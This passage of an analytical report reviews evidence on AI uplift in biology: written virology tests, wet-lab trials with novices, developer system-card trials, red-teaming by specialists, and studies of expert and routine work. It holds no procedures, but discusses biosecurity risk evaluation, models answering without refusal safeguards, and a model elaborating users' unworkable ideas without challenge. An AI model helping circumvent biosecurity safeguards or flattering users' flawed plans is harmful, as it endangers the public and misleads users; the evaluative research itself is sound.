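The likely explanation is that novices couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. Most of them (83%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Checking only helps someone who can recognise a mistake. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and a novice alone is right 10% of the time. If she replaces a third of the model's answers with her own, without knowing which are wrong, her score falls from 60% to about 43%. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

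Some of the gap also comes from comparing novices with the best model, which can be identified only after the test is marked. A novice choosing between several models would often have picked a worse one. On human pathogens, novices scored 41.3%, about the same as the average model's 41.1%.

The novices clearly beat the models on only one set, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. They scored 27.8%, and the best model scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. Leaked questions could also explain the gap. A few participants had come across some of them online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

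These novices were not very good at *elicitation*, which means getting a model to do the best work it can. A test of the model alone therefore overstates what most novices would get from it today, while a study like this one may understate what they would get with practice. Scale AI, which led the study with SecureBio, argues that developers should rely less on single questions and more on tests in which people work with a model over time. That seems right for measuring present risk. But the score a model gets on its own may be the better guide for a developer deciding about a model that people will use for years, because a novice could match that score on tests like these by copying the model's answers.

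Newer models also give novices more correct answers to copy. The version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested scored 64.7% on the questions about human pathogens, compared with an average of 41.1% for the models in Zhang's study. SecureBio thought that the model's tendency to withhold practical details would probably limit how much it helped novices, but did not systematically check whether a determined user could get around this.

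### Anthropic's planning trial

In a trial closer to the RAND exercise, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. It reported the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report it published with the model in May 2025. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as much, or about 63%.

Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in Anthropic's trials notable and cite it as one reason Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to the model. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people. With groups of that size, one or two unusually good or bad plans can change the uplift ratio a lot. For example, the same plans from the AI group would have given an uplift of 3.2 if the internet group had averaged 20%, and 2.1 if it had averaged 30%.

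Anthropic had decided that a fivefold uplift would signal a significant increase in risk. Epoch AI objected that the origin of this figure was unclear. The choice is also strange because five times 25% is 125%, so no group could have reached the threshold unless the marking scale went above 100%. Anthropic also didn't say exactly how much training the participants had, although the trial was meant to represent people without specialist knowledge.

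These problems make the pass mark nearly useless, but the result is still informative. A rise from about a quarter of the marks to well over half is much larger than RAND found with 2023 models. Meta found no significant uplift in a similar trial of Llama 3, an older model, for people with or without formal training. The trials suggest that AI's help with planning improved a good deal between 2023 and 2025, but they used different tasks and marking schemes, so it's impossible to say by how much.

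### From right answers to real ability

None of these people had to obtain materials, keep cells alive or repeat a failed step as money ran out, so even someone with a perfect score might not be able to do the work.

*AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, an article in the online publication AI Frontiers, gives the best reply to this. It accepts that high scores on theory tests leave doubt about practical use, but argues that the Virology Capabilities Test appears to settle the doubt because its questions are about wet-lab problems. SecureBio did write the test to cover tacit and visual knowledge. A model that can look at a photograph and suggest why an experiment failed offers some of what a beginner would normally learn from an experienced colleague.

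This answers part of the objection. The test covers practical knowledge that experts can put into words when asked, but not knowledge they can't express, such as a baker's feel for risen dough.

Whoever wrote the test question has already noticed that something was wrong, photographed it, described the relevant details and listed the possible explanations. A beginner may not notice the problem for days, and may leave out the detail that matters when she asks for help. Unlike someone taking a test, she can try a suggestion, see what happens and ask again, but that only helps if she can tell whether the suggestion worked.

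In Zhang's study, people with models were more confident in their answers than people without them, and somewhat better at judging when they were right. Yet when those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on paper, because they might waste several weeks before anyone discovers them.

The written-test studies are good evidence that lack of knowledge is less of a safeguard than it used to be, but poor evidence about how many novices could finish a practical project. Higher test scores can't answer Peppin and colleagues' question of whether better information leads to success at the later stages, which is why Hong and colleagues put novices in a laboratory.

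## How much does AI help novices in the laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, a non-profit called Active Site gave 153 beginners access to a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to teach themselves to use it. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time. The beginners with models were no more likely to complete the core work, which surprised many experts who had seen the models' test scores. But they did somewhat better on most of the separate tasks. Researchers still disagree about whether a lack of manual skill or bad advice held them back.

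### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, scheduled 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, a total of 156 hours for anyone who attended them all. Four in five participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than the novices in Zhang's study, but few had much experience. On a 30-point survey of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or less.

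The first of five tasks was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid. The next three were the core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA in the right combination (molecular cloning), and producing a virus that can't multiply by itself. These stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. The last task was measuring the amount of genetic material in a sample.

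Staff told participants what to produce, but participants had to find their own methods, learn the equipment, and pick what they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

All participants took a four-hour course on using AI models before they were randomly assigned to the AI group or the internet group. The study's laptops blocked all known AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search engines. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without the separate filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests, so refusals probably explain little of the result.

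The scientists who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure before the work began. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the eight weeks ended, but before they knew who had used AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, provided part of the funding. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

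### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). If the models made no difference, a result at least this favorable to them would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759).

Nine successes are too few to show how much models help. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had six successes to the other group's five. Even if models doubled a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 10%, the group with models would do no better than the other in about one in seven trials of this size. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to detect such a doubling reliably.

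Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio between the two success rates. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of finishing by about three quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. The trial still counts against a very large effect. Its designers had assumed that 18.8% of people would finish with the internet and 40.4% with models. At 40.4%, about 31 people with models would have finished, but four did.

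Five people in the internet group, all with very little laboratory experience, completed all three core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher or AI. Because so few succeeded, the true success rate for similar novices could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%.

### The separate tasks

More people completed the separate tasks, which makes differences between the groups easier to see. Active Site published these success rates:

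| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without them (P = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because people chose whether to keep attending, so the groups may no longer have been as similar as random assignment had made them. The study also tested several tasks, which makes it fairly likely that one would look promising by chance.

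People with AI models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average than people without them, and in fewer attempts. Part of the six-day difference comes from their higher success rate, because the calculation counts anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole period.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and in people's overall ability. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. So if 20% of beginners could do a task with the internet, the best guess is that 28% could do it with AI, but the real figure might be as low as 15% or as high as 52%. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.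 They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned from the start.

The gain of 1.4 times can't be compared directly with the gain of three and a half times in Zhang's written tests, because Zhang's novices started from only about 5%. More than half of the internet group in this study succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect help could have multiplied that rate by only 1.8.

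Hong and colleagues also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate at every step except the last step of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent ones would be, because anyone who drops out at the first step of a task also misses the later steps. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got, they put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

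The eight-week trial was too short to show whether a head start matters. Someone with no deadline might eventually finish if the remaining steps only take practice, but reaching those steps sooner would help little if they require a skill that most beginners never acquire alone.

The people who finished all three core tasks may also have been unusual. Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks predicts that about 2% of the group with models and 1% of the internet group would finish all three. The actual rates were two to six times as high, partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, and probably also because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others. An average over all novices may therefore be a poor guide to the few most likely to succeed, and only nine people in the trial finished all three tasks.

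### Why didn't the models help more?

Perhaps the beginners lacked manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some things better than text, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. During the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

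*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, SecureBio, October 2026) objects that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. It estimates that learning basic manual techniques takes days with a supervisor and weeks without one, learning to carry out a whole procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. The paper accepts that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but argues that people who count on inexperience as a protection overestimate how hard the basic skills are.

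The trial gives them some support. About four in five beginners passed the warm-up, and over half of those without AI managed cell culture. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But far fewer beginners managed the later tasks. Jia and colleagues also point to the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, each year, though those students generally have teachers and teammates.

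Bad advice is the other main explanation. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The problem was worst in molecular cloning. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without models, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

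*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what researchers from SecureBio and RAND found in the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. The researchers looked closely at an early part of the cloning task, choosing which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. People can do this part entirely on a computer, and it is the kind of work where one would expect a model to help most.

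Sixty people with models asked for materials, and only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 had used a wrong combination and four more had used a wrong method, which left 29 whose approach could have worked. Lack of manual skill had looked like the main problem because the original count showed that 56 of the 60 had asked for the right materials. Many of those 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

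Twelve of the 56 participants succeeded (21%), which is 41% of the 29 who chose the right pieces of DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate for the manual part, since those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench even with the right DNA. Someone careful enough to choose the right pieces may well be careful at pipetting too.

A rough calculation suggests how much difference better advice might have made. If all 60 people had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people, or 32% of the group with models, would have completed the cloning task, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. That would have been a clear gain on one task, but it would have done less for the whole set of tasks, because fewer than one in five people with models produced the virus.

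The internet group also had to choose the right pieces, and it asked for the correct materials about as often as the group with models. So the models' mistakes probably deprived their users of an advantage without leaving them much worse off than people who searched the web.

Poor prompts may have caused some of the bad advice. Everyone had taken the course, but 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, which can be the quickest way to describe a failed experiment. Some participants hardly used the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

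In cell culture, people who used the models more were not reliably more successful, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a benefit. The amount of use is also a poor measure of skill with the models, since someone who is stuck may ask many bad questions.

These causes can also add to one another, since a vague question makes a wrong answer more likely and a beginner may not recognise that the answer is wrong. Judging by the transcripts, bad advice seems to have been at least as big a problem in cloning as lack of manual skill. In cell culture, where people could get usable step-by-step instructions, the models seem to have helped.

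The mix of causes affects how long the trial's result will stay relevant. Developers can correct bad advice in the next model, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. But a new model won't by itself improve beginners' manual skills.

### Los Alamos and the UK institute

The results look more favorable to AI in a much smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day exercise with bacteria. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use o1, an OpenAI model older than most of those in the Active Site trial.

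On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the exercise, compared with one of the five without it. Even if o1 made no difference, the AI group would lead by at least that much about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had succeeded, but laboratory tests confirmed only three and two of those successes. Experts stepped in when people were stuck, sometimes by helping them write a prompt, so the pilot didn't test what novices can do without expert help.

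The false details about equipment that confused volunteers came mostly from an earlier version of the experiment, in which volunteers used ChatGPT with voice and video. The text answers from o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but they were often so long that they slowed people down.

The pilot's exercise was too easy, because most people could complete it without AI once they had help and a second try. The pilot's researchers recommend using a task that almost nobody can complete with the internet alone, so that AI has room to improve the results. The Active Site trial's core tasks were that hard, but almost nobody could complete them with AI either. A good trial needs a task that is nearly impossible without AI and reasonably achievable with it, which is hard to choose before anyone knows how much AI helps.

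The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a more alarming account in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI wrote that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model. Novices who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

These findings conflict with the Active Site result less than they first appear to. In that trial, too, some novices with models succeeded at hard laboratory work. Four completed all the core tasks, as did five people without models. AISI didn't say how many people took part, what share succeeded, or whether there was a comparison group, so its report doesn't show how much of the success was due to AI. AISI said it hoped to publish more of these results later.

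AISI and Active Site found different patterns among heavy users, but neither pattern shows how using a model more would affect a given person's work. Keen and careful people may ask more questions and also do better work, which would produce AISI's pattern even if the answers were useless. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit in Active Site's data.

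AISI did publish a comparison of written plans, in which non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, about 54% of the group with models would have. AISI also tested some model-written plans in a laboratory and found them feasible, but did not test whether beginners could carry them out. The comparison of plans fits the Active Site trial fairly well, since people with models in that trial got started more easily but rarely finished.

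### What a laboratory trial leaves out

Righetti, who was also a senior author on the trial, discussed its limits in a post for METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems. He thinks the trial made the risk from mid-2025 models look lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. But he doesn't claim to know whether such trials overstate or understate what AI would do outside them.

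A trial can understate how much AI helps novices because the result depends on the users as well as the model. Many people take a long time to learn to use AI well, and other companies can take months to build tools that make a new model easier to use. Participants in this trial also couldn't study between sessions. A determined person could spend far longer than 156 hours in the laboratory and get much better at using the models.

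In other ways the trial was easier than working alone. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never required participants to connect the tasks into one project. They warn against concluding that the participants could have set up a working laboratory or completed a project without more expertise or resources.

These simplifications probably raised success rates in both groups, so they don't necessarily exaggerate the difference between the groups. Planning and organizing a project is largely desk work, and models have helped novices more with desk work than at the bench. The trial could therefore overstate how many novices would succeed in the real world and understate how much AI would improve their chances.

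The trial also tested only novices. Righetti points out that AI might help a team of experts design something new, and that this would be much harder to study. Researchers would have to recruit experts and decide what counts as success in work nobody has done before, and the research itself would need closer oversight.

Timing is a more practical problem. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, one of the written tests. He therefore thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got access to two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in its last weeks. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026,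 most of the models they had tested were no longer the best available.

Righetti suggests running a trial about every six months and using the results to check cheaper written tests, which developers can repeat for each model. This approach could work when a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. It would be much less useful for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them once they are released.

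No known laboratory trial has tested novices using 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, and expected that such trials could find greater uplift. Their evidence that models now give better advice supports that expectation, but it doesn't show how many more novices would succeed.

The next trial will have a baseline for how many novices can do this work without AI, which experts disagreed about widely before 2025. Righetti says that a gain of 15 percentage points, for example, would now be easier to interpret. That gain would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 22%, or 17 people out of 77 instead of four. A trial of the same size would probably detect a gain that large, but it could easily miss a smaller one that still mattered for security.

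## Do professionals gain before novices?

A trained biologist already has the manual skills that many beginners in the Active Site trial lacked. She also asks a model more precise questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. The expert-first argument is that these advantages will let trained people reach a useful or dangerous level of performance with AI sooner than novices, even if novices gain more in relative terms. Studies in biology support parts of this argument, but beginners have gained the most in some ordinary jobs.

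### What training adds

In a hypothetical project with three desk steps and four bench steps, a beginner has a 50% chance of getting each step right. A biologist working outside her own speciality also has a 50% chance at each desk step, but 90% at each bench step. Without AI, the beginner finishes the project 0.8% of the time and the biologist 8% of the time. If a model ensures that both get every desk step right, each becomes eight times as likely to finish, but the beginner's chance rises only to 6%, while the biologist's rises to 66%. Better help with desk work can't raise the beginner's chance further, because she now fails only at bench steps.

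An expert's ability to spot mistakes matters in a different way. Suppose a beginner and a biologist each use a model to write a ten-step plan that fails if any step is wrong. The beginner accepts whatever the model suggests, while the biologist catches and corrects half of its mistakes.

| Steps the model gets right | Beginner's chance of a sound plan | Biologist's chance of a sound plan |
|---|---|---|
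| 60% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 80% | 11% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% |

The biologist is about eighteen times as likely as the beginner to end up with a sound plan when they use the weakest model, but only 1.3 times as likely when they use the strongest. An expert's judgement therefore gives her less of an advantage as models make fewer mistakes. Her lead may shrink even faster than the table suggests if the remaining mistakes are the ones she finds hardest to see. Manual skill keeps its value for longer, until robots or better teaching can replace it.

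The argument also depends on how much the professionals can already do. A specialist who could finish the whole project without AI might finish it faster with a model, but she wouldn't be newly capable. The people most likely to become newly capable have some training but lack one or two specialities. Past attackers have often had training. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

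### Trained biologists on paper

OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 compared 50 biologists, who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, with the 50 students described earlier. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone did five written research tasks, and specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised their average completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each half of a group had only about 25 people, so the study could have detected only very large effects. GPT-4 did not save either group any time.

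OpenAI gave only the biologists a research version of the model that answered risky questions without refusing. Refusals could explain much of the students' smaller gain, so these figures are weaker early support for the expert-first argument than they seem. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as biologists without it, which suggests that the model could already replace some training.

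Two years later, Anthropic published a trial of PhD biologists in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants, who had no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview without the safeguards that make it refuse. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human partner, so the trial produced 33 protocols but had only 28 participants.

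Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also reports that the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group. But nobody produced a complete protocol. The best had two critical failures, and all but two participants had at least four.

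Anthropic had decided in advance to call the result notable if the average fell below 1.8 failures, or 10% of the 18 possible. Even at that average, most protocols would be useless. If a writer had an independent 10% chance of making each of the 18 mistakes, she would avoid all of them only about 15% of the time. At the Mythos group's rate, she would avoid them all less than 1% of the time. Mistakes probably cluster in the work of weaker participants, so the best participants would have better odds than this.

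The comparison between models is less reliable. In an earlier trial, ten people with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the Opus 4.6 group had three days. That could explain the difference, but so could chance, because the groups were so small.

The five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, so PhD biologists working with the model did no better on average than the model alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, there may have been uplift, but there was no sign of synergy. This counts against the expert-first argument, which assumes that trained people correct a model's mistakes. If their training added so little here, a novice might have done nearly as well by copying out the model's protocol. But the trial included no novices and five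 protocols are a small sample, so it can't settle the question.

Anthropic also ran a red-teaming exercise, in which more than a dozen virologists, weapons-defence researchers and other specialists tried to get dangerous help from a model so that the company could judge the risk. The results fit the expert-first argument better. The typical specialist thought the model saved an expert meaningful time, but only two of the biologists compared it to consulting a knowledgeable colleague. Most of them used it to develop a plan that they thought had only narrow gaps.

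Ten PhD biologists from outside the field did much worse on a related planning exercise. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work, and some noticed that the model had developed participants' unworkable ideas at length without challenging them. A specialist would have been less likely to propose those ideas. If a model builds on whatever idea it receives, people who start with better ideas will benefit more from it.

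Several of the specialists nevertheless thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might partly be an illusion, because people are bad at recognising errors outside their own field. The same warning applies to any study that measures uplift by asking people how much AI helped them.

### When generalists beat specialists

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, has evidence on both sides. In chemistry, testers found that the model gave better help to users with more expertise. But people without that expertise also did significantly better with the model than a comparison group with only the internet.

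Specialist knowledge seemed to give no advantage in an exercise on crop protection. Six PhD biologists, each paired with a skilled user of language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

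That is possible, but if all six pairs had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. The partners may also have made a difference, since a biologist whose partner knows how to question a model has an advantage over one who has to learn. All the generalists had PhDs in a related subject, so the exercise suggests that AI may close the gap between neighbouring specialities, but it didn't test people with no background in biology.

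The pairs finished the work in 16 hours. Graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but this was not measured. Even a much smaller saving would matter to professionals, since many projects fail because the people who could do them don't have time.

A model working alone already competes with professionals on some computer-based work. In a task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, participants study a small set of measurements, then predict how other genetic sequences will behave and design new ones. Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for this work. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 made better predictions than 90% of them, and one of its eight attempts at design beat the best human result.

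The comparison may even have favored the people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's tests of the next version, estimates that people had two to ten times the model's resources, measured by cost. It also says that Anthropic's human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Studies of specialists may well stay this small, because specialists are few and their time is expensive.

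These studies use "expert" as inconsistently as "novice". The Mythos Preview card describes its PhD biologists as "human experts", while the Mythos 5 card refers to a "non-expert PhD exercise". Someone with a doctorate in a neighbouring field can therefore count as an expert in one study and a non-expert in another. To work out which capability comes first, it is more useful to ask which skills a person lacks and whether a model can supply them.

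### Professionals at the bench

No published randomised trial appears to have compared trained biologists doing laboratory work with and without AI. This is a serious gap because experts' manual skill is the safest basis for arguing that they will gain from AI before novices do.

Experts are also harder to study than beginners. If one scientist takes four days to do a job and another takes ten, a 20% time saving is hard to detect. Researchers could instead compare each scientist's results with and without AI on similar tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did with novices. Half of the scientists would use AI for the first task and half for the second. But someone who learns a technique from the model in the first task can still use it in the second.

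The published evidence consists of demonstrations in which a model designs experiments and professionals or robots carry them out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes one involving a common, harmless method for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. GPT-5 proposed changes to the method, scientists tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose further changes. From the same amount of DNA, the final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original.

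Most of this gain came from one simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria, which improved the result 36-fold by itself. A more original change to the chemistry improved it 2.6-fold. OpenAI doesn't expect the new chemistry to compete with the standard method for most purposes, and many of the other promising changes had smaller effects when the scientists retested them. The demonstration shows that GPT-5 can give trained people ideas that work in the lab, but it doesn't measure uplift because no comparison group tried to improve the method without AI.

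In the same project, a robot repeated one of the early experiments. It reproduced most of the improvement that people had obtained, but grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs to handle liquids and cells more like a person does. This skill is another example of tacit knowledge that professionals already have.

In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), robots did most of the physical work. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and asked it to lower the cost of making a test protein without growing living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next ones. The cost fell to $422 a gram, about 40% below the previous best of $698.

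*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives a fuller account, in which Ginkgo's staff did much more than load the machines. GPT-5 noted early on from the data that repeated measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40%. Fixing this took staff with laboratory experience, who adjusted the ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately and brought the typical variation down to 17%.

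Performance jumped in the fourth round, after the staff had improved two of the main ingredients and given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper with the previous record. Smith and colleagues credit these changes together, so the model's share of the saving is unknown. (OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures, while Smith and colleagues report 29,527.) The saving and the higher yield were for one protein and may not carry over to others.

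A novice would find it hard to copy either demonstration at home, because both needed a working laboratory, suitable equipment and people who knew what to do when something went wrong. Automated laboratories could eventually make hands-on training less of an advantage, if customers with little training can send them work. For now, the organizations best placed to use these laboratories already employ professionals.

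### Support agents and programmers

In ordinary work, the best-known evidence against the expert-first argument comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during customer conversations. With the tool, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced and skilled agents hardly improved.

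The tool was trained on earlier conversations, including those handled by the company's best agents. It could therefore give beginners some of what experienced agents had learned on the job, while the experienced agents had little need for it. The company didn't assign the tool at random, so the study is weaker in that respect than a randomised trial, but it covered thousands of people doing their real jobs.

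METR's 2025 trial studied a very different group, 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

Someone who knows a project well may do a task faster than she can explain it to a model and check the result. The trial is good evidence that experience doesn't guarantee a gain from AI, but it included no beginners, so it doesn't show that they would have done better. It also casts doubt on people's estimates of their own time savings, since these programmers were wrong about whether they had saved any time at all.

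METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but the margins of error for both estimates included zero. METR considered the results unreliable because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. This probably made the measured saving too small. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps experienced programmers now.

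More recent studies find that AI greatly increases the amount of code programmers produce, but increases finished software by less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) found pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually checks before accepting it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%.

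Both of those last figures could be true because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast but doesn't speed up reviewing, testing, deciding what to build or any other part of the work. If writing code had taken 36% of the total time, releases would become 1.3 times as frequent. Speeding up the writing even more would help little, because the other 64% of the work would still take as long. Some of the extra code may also be of little value, in which case writing could have taken more than 36% of the time.

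Experienced programmers usually review other people's code. If AI helps a junior programmer write more, a senior programmer can end up with more to check. The junior's measured gain is then larger, even though the team depends more on the senior than before. A study that counts each person's output would miss this greater dependence.

### When AI narrows the gap

AI narrows the gap between beginners and experts when a beginner can use the model's answer as it stands. Customer support often meets this condition because most problems have come up before, the answer is short, and the customer soon says whether it worked. Many written biology questions meet it too, which helps explain why novices with models could outscore specialists in Zhang's study.

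The gap between professionals and novices tends to widen when the model's answer is only a starting point. The user then has to describe the problem properly, reject bad suggestions and do whatever the model can't. Long plans require more of this judgement than single questions do, and laboratory work also requires manual skill.

Whether the gap has narrowed also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate at a task from 1% to 5%, and trained people's from 40% to 70%. Trained people were 40 times as likely to succeed as novices and are now 14 times as likely, but their lead has grown from 39 percentage points to 65. If the threshold for having the capability is succeeding in half of all attempts, trained people have reached it and novices are still far below it.

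The expert-first argument is most convincing in this sense, and it holds better for laboratory work than for written work. Experts' lead on written work could be short, because a novice can copy a model's protocol as easily as a biologist can. But Anthropic cautions that, even for experts, a large gap would remain between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out successfully in the laboratory.

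A direct test would give novices and trained biologists the same task and let half of each group use the same model. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2024 but gave the two groups different versions of GPT-4. No published trial appears to have made this comparison with a 2026 model, in either written or laboratory tasks.

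## How far has AI automated routine work?

AI models can now do individual office tasks well enough that professionals often prefer the results to a human expert's. They complete large freelance projects to a professional standard far less often, and robots do little routine manual work outside places built to suit them. More firms are using AI, but its effects on profits and jobs are hard to measure. Most of the best tests use skilled work, so there is less evidence about routine work than the amount of research suggests.

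### Single tasks, judged blind

The best-known test of office work is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American economic output. These occupations account for a lot of total pay and consist mostly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

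For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. Some may have guessed, since the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which graders judged its work as good as the expert's or better. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest at 47.6%. GPT-4o, released the year before, scored 12.4%.

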